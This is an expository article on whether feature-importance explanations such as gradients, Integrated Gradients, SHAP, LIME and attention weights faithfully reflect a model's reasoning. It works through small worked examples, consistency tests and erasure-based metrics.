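# Faithfulness of feature-importance explanations and the undefined decision mechanism

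## Feature-importance scores and what it means for them to be faithful

A feature-importance explanation is a list of numbers that accompanies one prediction of a machine-learning model. Each number belongs to one feature of the input (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) and should show how much that feature mattered to the prediction. The list is also called an attribution, or a heat map or saliency map when the numbers are displayed as colors over a text or picture. Developers use these lists to find out why a model made a mistake, and a doctor might use one to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. In the United States, a lender who refuses someone credit has to name the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) explains that the official interpretation of this rule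 requires reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed choosing those reasons by importance score.

All of these uses require the scores to be faithful, which roughly means that they reflect how the model actually reached its prediction. A list of scores can look sensible without being faithful. It is also hard to say what would make scores faithful, and the difficulty begins with the methods that produce them.

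### How the scores come about

A model can be treated as a function f that takes an input x with features x₁, …, xₙ and returns a number, such as an image classifier's score for "gazelle" or a language model's score for a candidate next word. An explainer is a method that turns f and x into a list of importance scores. Different explainers often produce different lists for the same prediction. In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) applied three explainers to a language model's prediction of *are* after "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", and each explainer distributed the importance differently across the sentence.

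Vanilla gradient, the simplest of the three, scores each feature by a partial derivative:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used derivatives to score the importance of each pixel to an image classifier. In a linear model, the class score is a weighted sum of pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a weighted sum approximates it near any given image, and the weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. Computing them takes a single backward pass through the network. Text needs one more step because a language model represents each word as a vector of numbers, and each number has its own derivative. Ding and Koehn multiply each derivative by the corresponding number and add up the products to get one score per word.

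Derivatives can jump about between two images that look identical to a person. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, therefore averaged the gradient over n copies of the input, each with some random noise ε added:

φᵢ = (1/n) · Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + εₖ)

Averaging does nothing for another weakness of the gradient, which is that it sees only the immediate surroundings of the input. Take f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for an output that it alone produced. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this example to motivate Integrated Gradients. Their explainer needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. It adds up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline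 to the input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

With a baseline of 0, x now gets a score of 1 for the flat function above. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

Attention weights are a by-product of the model's design. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, built a translation network that searches the source sentence for the parts relevant to the next word. As *Factored Neural Machine Translation* (2016) describes the mechanism, the network computes a coefficient for each input position, turns the coefficients into weights with a softmax (which makes them positive and sum to one) and passes on the weighted sum. Whether these weights can be read as importance scores is disputed. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that they frequently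 do not correlate with gradient scores, and that very different weights can go with equivalent predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, answered that the conclusion depends on how one defines explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants faithful importance scores might as well start with the existing explainers designed to produce them.

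Erasure dispenses with derivatives. In its plainest form it removes one feature and records the drop:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x without feature i)

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, set a word's vector to zero and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some scores were negative because the model did better without the word. For example, the word "revelatory" worsened a sentiment classifier's prediction for a review that called a film flat "but with a revelatory performance". For images, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covers one portion at a time and monitors the classifier's output.

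LIME and SHAP remove features in groups. To compute LIME scores, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, switch random subsets of the features off, run the model on every altered copy z, and fit a linear model g to the outputs by minimising

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where the weight π(z) shrinks as z gets further from the original input. The coefficients of g are the scores, and a cap on how many may differ from zero keeps the list short enough to read. SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, who borrowed the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Start with no features known, reveal them one after another, and note how much the expected output moves as each one arrives. The order makes a difference, so SHAP averages over all orders:

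φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S ranges over the sets of features that exclude i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression gives exactly these values under one choice of weights, which differs from the weights LIME normally uses.

### One function, several correct answers

Neural networks are too big to check by hand, so it helps to run the explainers on a model that isn't. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂. For the input (2, 3), the output is 6. Explainers that need a baseline or a value for a missing feature use 0.

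The derivative of the product with respect to x₁ is x₂, and with respect to x₂ it is x₁, so vanilla gradient gives (3, 2). With enough samples, SmoothGrad gives the same scores because the noise averages out. For Integrated Gradients, the straight line from (0, 0) passes through the points (2α, 3α), so the first score is 2 · ∫₀¹ 3α dα = 3 and the second is 3 · ∫₀¹ 2α dα = 3. Erasing either feature makes the product zero, which lowers the output by 6. SHAP averages over the two orders in which the features can be revealed. The feature revealed second gets the whole 6, so each feature scores 3 on average.

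| Explainer | x₁ | x₂ | Sum | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad | 3 | 2 | 5 | change in output per unit of a very small change in the feature |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 | share of the rise from baseline to input |
| SHAP | 3 | 3 | 6 | average rise when the feature arrives |
| Erasure | 6 | 6 | 12 | drop when the feature alone disappears |

LIME's scores depend on its settings. Suppose it fits a linear model with an intercept to all four on/off combinations of the two features and weights each combination by π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the straight-line distance from the original input's on/off pattern. Both features then score 6/(1 + w), where w is the weight of a copy with one feature off. Widening the kernel moves w towards 1 and the scores towards 3, while narrowing it moves the scores towards 6.

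Every number here is computed correctly, but the gradient gives x₁ the higher score, while the other methods score the two features equally. The erasure drops sum to 12 although the output is only 6, because erasing either feature alone reduces the product to zero, so each gets credit for the full output. Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (2, 0) changes the Integrated Gradients scores to (0, 6), because only x₂ changes along the path. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through the same function at the input (1, 1), call the result "disagreement without error", and conclude that no explainer is free of assumptions.

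Integrated Gradients and SHAP agree on the product, but they do not agree on every function. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), again with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients credits x₁ with the entire output of 1, while the Shapley method gives each feature a half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who present this example, admit that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective". Mathematical requirements do not settle the choice either, because the method depends on which set of conditions one accepts, and the proofs do not establish which set to accept. Lundberg and Lee proved that their scores are the only ones to meet one set of conditions, while Sundararajan and colleagues argued for Integrated Gradients from another. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the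 original uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients, and supply four sets of conditions that do single it out.

Explainers' results differ widely on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues, who ran six explainers on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. The obscurity of neural networks cannot be the only cause, because the lists also differ for the product x₁ · x₂, whose behavior is fully visible. They differ because "mattered" has several meanings and each explainer computes one of them.

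### Faithful and plausible

The usual definition of faithfulness comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on how NLP researchers evaluate explanations. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that many researchers conflate the two or don't say which they mean.

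An explanation can be faithful or convincing without being both, and *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) gives the extreme cases. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. Alternatively, one could ask people which features they would use themselves, then present their answer to them as the explanation of the model. They would find it very convincing, though it would have nothing to do with the model.

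Ribeiro and colleagues give a more ordinary example of low plausibility. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen. LIME attributed one of its predictions to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. However, "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class, so the classifier could have learned the word as a shortcut. This is good circumstantial evidence for the explanation, though it does not prove that the model used the shortcut. A reader who judged by plausibility alone would miss this evidence, reject the explanation and keep the classifier. More generally, as Lyu and colleagues describe, an explanation can look wrong either because the model works in a way no person would or because the explanation misrepresents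 the model, and its plausibility does not show which.

The opposite combination, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, is the dangerous one. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge acts on grounds that played no part in the prediction, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest this may be the worst case. People can also create such explanations deliberately. Lyu and colleagues describe how Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to put hardly any attention on words like "he" and "she" while still relying on gender. Anyone who read the attention weights as importance scores would have wrongly concluded that the model was unbiased.

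An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional heat map that highlights random content words when the model's output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the maps with content words more convincing, so they trust the model when it is right, doubt it when it is wrong, and do better at their task. The map carries information about whether to believe the output, but it is wrong by construction about which words produced that output. A milder version could easily happen by accident, since any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will help users.

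Nevertheless, the evidence offered for an explainer is sometimes evidence of plausibility. Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad by eye, checking whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. They acknowledged that they had no ground truth and that the noisy maps they were cleaning up might faithfully describe what the network does. Lundberg and Lee supported SHAP partly with user studies of its agreement with human intuition, and Jacovi and Goldberg list the SHAP paper among those that conflate plausibility and faithfulness. More recently, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested training methods meant to steer models towards the right evidence. Some of these methods made gradient-based explanations more plausible fairly reliably but, by a measure that perturbs the input, only sometimes made them more faithful, so one could not infer faithfulness from plausibility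 in those experiments.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no test of faithfulness should involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. That is right for a large network, but not understanding the model seems to be only part of the difficulty. The product x₁ · x₂ is easy to understand, yet it is still unclear whether (3, 2), (3, 3) or (6, 6) is the faithful list of scores.

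### What the scores would have to match

To check whether a list of scores matches how the model reached its prediction, one first has to define that process. Jacovi and Goldberg ask what a model's reasoning process is and how two such processes can be compared. Ding and Koehn call whatever in the model produces the prediction the "decision mechanism", and concede that there is no standard definition of the term and no practical method of comparison.

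Two programs can compute the same product in different ways. One might multiply x₁ by x₂. Another might compute ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4, which equals the product everywhere; at (2, 3) it gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. Every explainer in the table returns the same scores for both programs, because each uses only the values or the derivatives of f. If the decision mechanism is the relation between inputs and outputs, the scores should be the same. If it includes the steps in between, one list of scores has to describe two different mechanisms, the second of which combines the features before doing anything else.

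Lyu and colleagues later found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness in the literature, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) still finds that most authors either define it informally or equate it with the outcome of particular tests. Researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, so they use proxies whose results can vary across tasks and models. Shanklin and colleagues show that three common criteria, two of them based on erasure, can give opposite rankings of the same two explanations. To address the lack of a definition, Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions that underlie the existing tests. Ding and Koehn used these assumptions to derive a working definition that does not describe the decision mechanism and requires only that the scores stay consistent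 under changes that should not affect it.

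## Jacovi and Goldberg's three assumptions and the working definition drawn from them

Jacovi and Goldberg looked at how NLP researchers had been testing explanations for faithfulness and found no consistent, formal definition behind the tests. Researchers typically introduced a test for some property they believed good explanations should have, and the test then served as their paper's definition of faithfulness. These definitions were often inconsistent with each other, but the tests shared a small set of unstated assumptions about how models reason. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote down three, presented them as the working definitions then in use rather than proposing their own, and left the discussion of their merit to future work.

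### The three assumptions

The Model Assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. One corollary is that an explainer is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. Researchers have used this to construct counterexamples. Wiegreffe and Pinter, for instance, trained models to imitate an original model's predictions while producing different attention weights. Another corollary is that an explanation is unfaithful if it results in different decisions from those of the model it explains. This applies most directly to explanations that can make predictions themselves, such as a decision tree or a list of rules. Researchers measure how often these predictions agree with the model's and call the rate fidelity. For explanations that make no predictions, such as a list of scores, Jacovi and Goldberg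 point to Doshi-Velez and Kim's proposal of forward simulation, in which people see the input and the explanation but not the model, and try to guess the model's output.

Under the Prediction Assumption, a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning about them is similar. An explainer is therefore unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Kindermans and colleagues shifted all inputs by a constant and checked whether the explanation changed while the decision stayed the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola generalised the idea by requiring explanations to remain stable under small perturbations of the input. Such perturbations are hard to make in text because words, unlike pixel values, cannot be changed by small amounts.

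According to the Linearity Assumption, some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others, and the parts contribute independently of each other. Its corollary is that heat maps can be faithful "under certain circumstances". Erasure tests depend on this assumption. If the scores are right, deleting the highest-scored words should change the decision and deleting the lowest-scored words should not. Jacovi and Goldberg add in a footnote that they do not necessarily endorse the assumption. Even the product x₁ · x₂ violates it, because what x₁ contributes depends on x₂.

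### Guidelines, and the case against a yes-or-no verdict

Most of Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines are meant to keep human expectations out of the evaluation. They advise researchers to state whether they are measuring faithfulness or plausibility, and not to infer faithfulness from people's ratings of the explanations or from how well users perform with them. They also advise against using gold labels, the correct answers supplied by human annotators. An explainer has to account for a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones, and relying on gold labels favours explanations of what the model should have done.

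The remaining guideline concerns models that are supposedly interpretable by design. Rudin, for example, argues for building such models instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that still needs to be verified with the same tests as any other explanation. They cite attention as a cautionary example because researchers had treated it as inherently interpretable before several papers cast doubt on its faithfulness.

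They also objected to how researchers used the assumptions. Many papers treated faithfulness as a yes-or-no property and gave a counterexample to show that some explainer lacked it. Jacovi and Goldberg expected researchers to keep finding counterexamples indefinitely. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and therefore loses information, so by the pigeonhole principle there must be inputs on which the two differ. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask for graded criteria for when a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or region of the input space.

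The pigeonhole argument seems to prove less than this. If there are more possible reasoning processes than possible explanations, some different processes must share an explanation, which makes that explanation incomplete but not necessarily wrong. Whether a list of scores deviates from the model's reasoning depends on what the scores are meant to show about that reasoning. However, the case for grading faithfulness does not need the pigeonhole principle. One counterexample in a vast input space refutes strict faithfulness, but it is nearly useless to someone who wants to know whether an explainer is good enough for film reviews.

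### The working definition

Ding and Koehn needed a measurable criterion, so they call an interpretation faithful if its importance scores remain consistent under changes that should not alter the model's internal decision mechanism. They credit this working definition to Jacovi and Goldberg, but the 2020 paper contains no such definition and poses the formalisation of faithfulness as a challenge to the community. The definition is Ding and Koehn's own reading, and a reasonable one. It generalises the corollaries about models with the same decisions and inputs with similar outputs, but it differs significantly in requiring the model's mechanism, rather than its decisions, to stay the same.

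To state the definition formally, let E(f, x) be the list of scores that explainer E produces for model f at input x. Let t be a change that turns the pair (f, x) into another pair (f′, x′), and let T(f, x) be the set of all such changes that preserve the decision mechanism. The requirement is then

for every t in T(f, x): E(f, x) ≈ E(f′, x′)

When t changes only the input, Ding and Koehn call agreement between the two lists input consistency and link it to the Prediction Assumption. When t changes only the model, they call it model consistency and link it to the Model Assumption. They do not test consistency across different predictions, because most users would want different predictions to have different explanations. They measure similarity with the Pearson correlation, which equals 1 whenever one list is an increasing linear function of the other, so doubling every score would count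 as perfectly consistent.

One of their examples pairs "The nun bought the son a gift because" with "The woman bought the boy a gift because". The model's next word is "she" in both cases. The substitution replaces two nouns but keeps their genders. If the model chooses the pronoun by gender, "woman" should get about the same score as "nun", "boy" about the same score as "son", and the other words should keep their scores.

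The formula does not specify how similar the lists have to be or which changes belong to T. The second question is much harder, because deciding what belongs to T amounts to deciding what a decision mechanism is. The definition does not solve the problem that Jacovi and Goldberg raised, but it restates it as a question about T, which a tester can sometimes get around.

### Testing without a known right answer

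The practical advantage is that a tester doesn't need to know the correct scores, only to judge that the mechanism stayed the same. People can often do this without knowing what the mechanism is. For example, someone can reorder the units in a hidden layer of a network, moving their weights with them, and be certain that the network still does the same computation without knowing what the computation is about.

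Software testers use the same trick. For many programs, testers have no feasible way to check whether an output is correct, which is known as the oracle problem. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed running the program again on a related input and checking whether the two outputs are consistent. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. Confirming that a path is the shortest is hard in a large network. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from a to b must equal that from b to a. If the program returns two different distances, it contains an error, even though the tester doesn't know which distance is wrong.

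*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption Frameworks* (2026), a paper on testing encryption software, gives the general form of this kind of test. The tester transforms a source input, runs the program on both versions and checks whether the outputs stand in a prescribed relation. For example, a sine function must return the same value for x and π − x. In a consistency test, the program is the explainer, and its input is the pair (f, x). The transformation is the change that preserves the mechanism, and the prescribed relation is that the two lists of scores are similar.

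The identity sin(x) = sin(π − x) is a theorem, but the path example holds only under a condition, and Chen and colleagues warn that it does not apply to a directed graph. In a city with one-way streets, the trip back can be longer than the trip there, so a correct program can return two different distances. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) describes this as a critical challenge for metamorphic testing, because a violation may come from a fault in the software or from a relation that does not fit the input. The analogy with neural networks is weaker in this respect, since a tester can look up whether the streets are one-way, but there is usually nowhere to look up whether a network's decision mechanism stayed the same.

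Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, applied metamorphic testing to SHAP and LIME. They trained 85 models on each of two data sets and kept those with an error within 15% of the best, which left 16 models for Californian house prices and 27 for red wine quality. One of the five relations they checked requires that changing a feature with a score near zero have no meaningful effect on the prediction or the explanation. On average, 26% to 33% of the low-scored features violated it.

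Spieker and colleagues do not conclude from this that the scores were incorrect. All the features may matter, so that even the lowest-ranked one has some effect, or a feature that is unimportant overall may interact with others on certain inputs. They say that a violation of any of their relations does not necessarily mean the explainer has failed. This relation uses the explainer's own scores to determine which changes should be harmless, whereas a consistency test in Ding and Koehn's sense needs some independent reason to think the changes are harmless.

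### What a failed test and a passed test can establish

The logic of a consistency test fits on one line:

faithful scores and a preserved mechanism → consistent scores

If the scores are inconsistent, at least one of the two conditions on the left is false. The tester can blame the explainer only after ruling out a change in the mechanism. Lyu and colleagues give the example of two photos of a cat that differ only in the length of its fur. The model labels both "cat" with similar confidence, but it might recognise the first cat by the shape of its body and the second by the shape of its ears. Faithful scores would then have to differ, and a consistency test would wrongly mark the explainer as unfaithful. They also cite evidence from Ju and colleagues that some models that select a rationale give semantically similar texts the same label through different reasoning.

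An inconsistent result is stronger evidence against an explainer when the tester is more certain that the mechanism stayed the same. Suppose a tester considers the explainer equally likely to be faithful or unfaithful, expects an unfaithful explainer to be inconsistent half the time, and is 90% sure that the change preserved the mechanism. A faithful explainer would then be inconsistent at most 10% of the time, so after an inconsistent result the odds are at least 5 to 1 that the explainer is unfaithful. If the tester is only 50% sure about the mechanism, the same result may leave the odds even. A consistent result is weak evidence in either case, because it can raise the odds in favour of the explainer to at most 2 to 1.

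Repeating the test with other changes strengthens the evidence for faithfulness but never proves it. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), which is about explanations in words, points out that a favourable verdict on a single explanation can only be temporary, because a later edit may reveal an inconsistency. Even trying every change in T would not prove faithfulness. An explainer could ignore the model and score each word by its position in the sentence, giving 1 to the first word, 2 to the second and so on. When a test replaces words one for one, or replaces the model, this explainer's two lists of scores are identical and their correlation is exactly 1.

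Jacovi and Goldberg seem to have overlooked this. They remark that if all models that perfectly mimic a model's decisions also yield the same explanations, those explanations could in theory count as faithful. The position scores meet that condition, but they fail another that Jacovi and Goldberg expect, which is that dissimilar decisions have dissimilar explanations. However, if any explainer satisfies both demands, so does a second one that multiplies all its scores by −1, because the new scores change exactly when the old ones do. The second explainer ranks the features in the opposite order, so unless the order makes no difference, at least one of the two must be wrong.

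The product x₁ · x₂ shows the same limit without a deliberately silly explainer. One program multiplies the inputs directly, and another computes the product using squares. If a tester treats the two programs as the same mechanism, vanilla gradient, SHAP and erasure all pass, even though their lists of scores are incompatible with one another. If the tester treats them as different mechanisms, the definition imposes no requirement on this pair. Neither choice helps the tester decide between the lists.

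Conversely, *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that two reasoning processes can assign similar relevance to their inputs while performing completely different operations on them, and treats similarity of relevance as a necessary but not sufficient condition. Consistency should also be treated as necessary but not sufficient. Read literally, Ding and Koehn's definition makes it sufficient, since an interpretation "is faithful if" its scores stay consistent. The position scores would then be faithful. However, Ding and Koehn introduce the definition as a proxy, and it makes good sense as a requirement for faithful scores.

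### Which half of each assumption a test needs

The Model and Prediction Assumptions are both "if and only if" statements, so each makes two claims. Jacovi and Goldberg do not separate these claims, but different tests depend on different ones, and some are much more plausible than others.

| Claim | Test that depends on it | Where the claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Two models with the same predictions have the same reasoning | model consistency | two sorting algorithms |
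| Two models with the same reasoning make the same predictions | fidelity, forward simulation | a model with random outputs |
| On similar inputs, similar decisions come from similar reasoning | input consistency | the two cat photos |
| On similar inputs, similar reasoning leads to similar decisions | requiring explanations to differ when decisions differ | inputs on either side of a threshold |

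Fidelity tests are the best justified. If following an explanation of a model's reasoning leads to a different answer from the model's, some part of the explanation must be wrong. This assumes that the same reasoning on the same input gives the same prediction, which is nearly self-evident for any model without randomness.

The corresponding claim about similar inputs is less reliable. A rule that approves loan applicants only if their credit score is above 600 makes the same comparison for applicants with scores of 599 and 601, but approves only the second. An explainer could therefore correctly return similar lists for both applicants.

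Consistency tests need the converse claims, which infer the same reasoning from the same behavior. Lyu and colleagues reject this inference for models, using sorting algorithms as a counterexample. Different sorting algorithms return the same output for every input but take entirely different steps, so it would be odd to insist that they all have the same explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which is whether an explanation produces the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which is whether it matches the model step by step. Under the Model Assumption, agreement in outputs in effect guarantees agreement in steps.

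Ding and Koehn's definition does not include the doubtful inference, because it refers to the mechanism and not to behavior. A tester who reorders hidden units can rely on knowledge of the network instead of arguing from its outputs. But Ding and Koehn's own model consistency test does need the inference, because they train a smaller model to mimic the original's behavior as closely as possible and conclude that the two have similar decision mechanisms. The definition is therefore better than the assumptions that inspired it, but testers will usually still need those assumptions to find changes they can use.

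Both assumptions are even harder to apply to modern chatbots. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, which makes it unclear what "the same predictions" means. Comparing the probabilities of possible outputs instead of a single sampled answer would remove some of this difficulty. The paper's other objection is harder to answer. Language models can react strongly to spacing, capitalisation and punctuation, so two inputs that look similar to any reader may not be similar for the model.

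### How later surveys have used the definition

Lyu and colleagues (2024) accept most of the guidelines, but the sorting algorithms and the cat photos suggest that they do not accept the two assumptions behind the consistency tests. They do not think functionally equivalent models must have the same explanation. They classify Ding and Koehn's paper as robustness evaluation, which they advise against using to measure faithfulness, although they grant that stable explanations are easier for people to understand.

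Jacovi and Goldberg do accept one test of the same form, the constant shift used by Kindermans and colleagues, because the model is invariant to the shift. They therefore seem to object less to consistency itself than to treating similar inputs and outputs as proof of similar reasoning. One test they recommend instead checks how well an explanation helps to predict the model's decisions. This test depends on the safer half of the Model Assumption. They also advise researchers to define faithfulness before the evaluation, state a test's assumptions and the cases where they do not hold, and separate the quality of the explanation from the capacities of the model, since unstable scores can come from either.

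Others keep consistency out of faithfulness altogether. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) sorted the mathematical definitions they found in the literature into four main properties and listed robustness, meaning how much an explanation changes with the input, separately from faithfulness. They note that robustness depends partly on how sharply the model's function curves, although an explanation can also change faster than the function does. Sarpong and Commey also treat stability and faithfulness as different quantities, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other. Separating the two avoids the mistake of calling an explainer faithful because it is stable, but it leaves no obvious place for the legitimate inference from inconsistency to unfaithfulness when the mechanism stayed the same.

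Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, go the other way. They restate Ding and Koehn's tests as two formulas,

model consistency = ρ(Ψ_M(F), Ψ_M′(F))

input consistency = ρ(Ψ(F), Ψ(F′))

where ρ is the Pearson correlation, Ψ the list of scores, M and M′ the original and the distilled model, and F and F′ the input features before and after the substitution. The formulas are accurate, but the text around them has dropped the important condition. Palikhe and colleagues describe input consistency as substituting words "while preserving the underlying decision", where Ding and Koehn had required the decision *mechanism* to stay the same. With that one word missing, the two cat photos would qualify as a valid test. The survey then reads higher consistency as greater faithfulness without mentioning that position scores, or any other stable nonsense, would come out on top.

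The consistency definition is not standard in surveys and papers from 2026. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still describes faithfulness informally, as accurate representation of the model's internal workings and decision-making. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies language models' explanations of their own answers, measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. This measure resembles forward simulation and does not require deciding whether two mechanisms are the same.

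Shanklin and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct measure of faithfulness. In their view, faithfulness is a common but incompletely specified relation between an explanation and a model, and every test fills in the missing parts: what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. Their framework covers tests that compare an explanation with the outputs of a fixed model, so it excludes model consistency. Input consistency also fits poorly, because it compares two lists of scores and may never check either against what the model does. They see a precedent for their view in later work by Jacovi and Goldberg, who described the requirement of faithfulness as "vague and incomplete" and proposed to complete it by asking what people take an explanation to claim.

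## Stating what the explanation claims about the model

Whether (3, 2), (3, 3) or (6, 6) is the accurate list of scores for the product x₁ · x₂ depends on what the scores mean. Shanklin and colleagues point out that readers can take a list of scores as a prediction of how much the output changes when each feature changes, as a ranking of the features, or as a selection of the top few. Even a short list of top features can mean that the prediction depends on those features, or that they would be enough to support the prediction without the rest.

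### Three claims and three measures

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text data sets, gave both readings of the short list a measure. Let s(x) be the probability that the model assigns to the class it predicted for x, and let R be the set of features that the explanation names. Then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Comprehensiveness is high when the prediction depends on the named features. Sufficiency is low when the named features support the prediction almost as well as the full input, so a lower sufficiency score is better. To apply the measures to a list of scores, DeYoung and colleagues take the k highest-scored words as R. They either set k to the average number of words human annotators marked in the data set, or average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Jacovi and Goldberg list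 both measures among the erasure tests that depend on the Linearity Assumption. Both are still used. For example, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports them for language models, with log-probabilities instead of probabilities.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat the scores as a prediction about the size of changes. They subtract a random perturbation I from the input and compare the drop that the scores φ predict with the drop that occurs:

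infidelity = E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Lower infidelity is better. The tester chooses the perturbations, and this choice determines which explainer wins. Yeh and colleagues proved that the gradient comes out best for vanishingly small changes to one feature. Erasure scores come out best when each perturbation sets one feature to zero, and Shapley values when the perturbations remove groups of features with a particular weighting. (In both cases one first converts the optimal φ into amounts of output by multiplying it by the feature values.)

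This explains the three lists for the product at (2, 3). The erasure scores (6, 6) correctly give the effect of removing either feature alone, but their sum overstates the effect of removing both. SHAP's scores (3, 3) add up to the correct effect of removing both, but each understates the effect of removing one feature alone. The gradient (3, 2) correctly gives the effect of a small change in each feature, per unit of change. Since each list is right about some perturbation, a tester can't show that any of them is wrong without first specifying which perturbations matter.

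### Opposite verdicts on one prediction

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a film review is negative as

s = 0.2 + 0.5 (x₁ or x₂) + 0.2 x₃

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ equal 1 if the review contains the words "boring", "tedious" and "overlong" respectively. The bracket equals 1 if at least one of "boring" and "tedious" is there. For a review with all three words, s = 0.9.

| Words named | s with only these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | s without these | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
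|---|---|---|---|---|
| boring | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| overlong | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| boring, overlong | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| boring, tedious | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If the explanation may name only one word, "boring" scores best on sufficiency and "overlong" scores best on comprehensiveness. "Boring" supports most of the prediction by itself, but deleting it changes nothing because "tedious" has the same effect. The metrics still disagree if the explanation may name two words, with "boring, overlong" best on sufficiency and "boring, tedious" best on comprehensiveness. Explainers differ in the same way. SHAP scores "boring", "tedious" and "overlong" 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, so its top word does well on sufficiency. Erasing one word at a time gives scores of 0, 0 and 0.2, so the top word does well on comprehensiveness.

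In Shanklin and colleagues' example of opposite rankings, switching a feature on never lowers the function's output, so the disagreement can arise even in a well-behaved model. It also occurs in DeYoung and colleagues' results. On five of their seven data sets, gradient scores do better than attention weights on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. For movie reviews, the gradient's comprehensiveness is 0.142 against 0.129 for attention, and its sufficiency, where lower is better, is 0.112 against 0.097. These margins are small. LIME beats both methods on both measures in all five data sets, so the choice of measure does not affect every comparison.

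Some measures test very little because certain explainers pass them by design. Sarpong and Commey mention the use of completeness as a test. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output, and Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy it automatically. For the product at (2, 3), the absurd scores (100, −94) would also pass, because they add up to 6.

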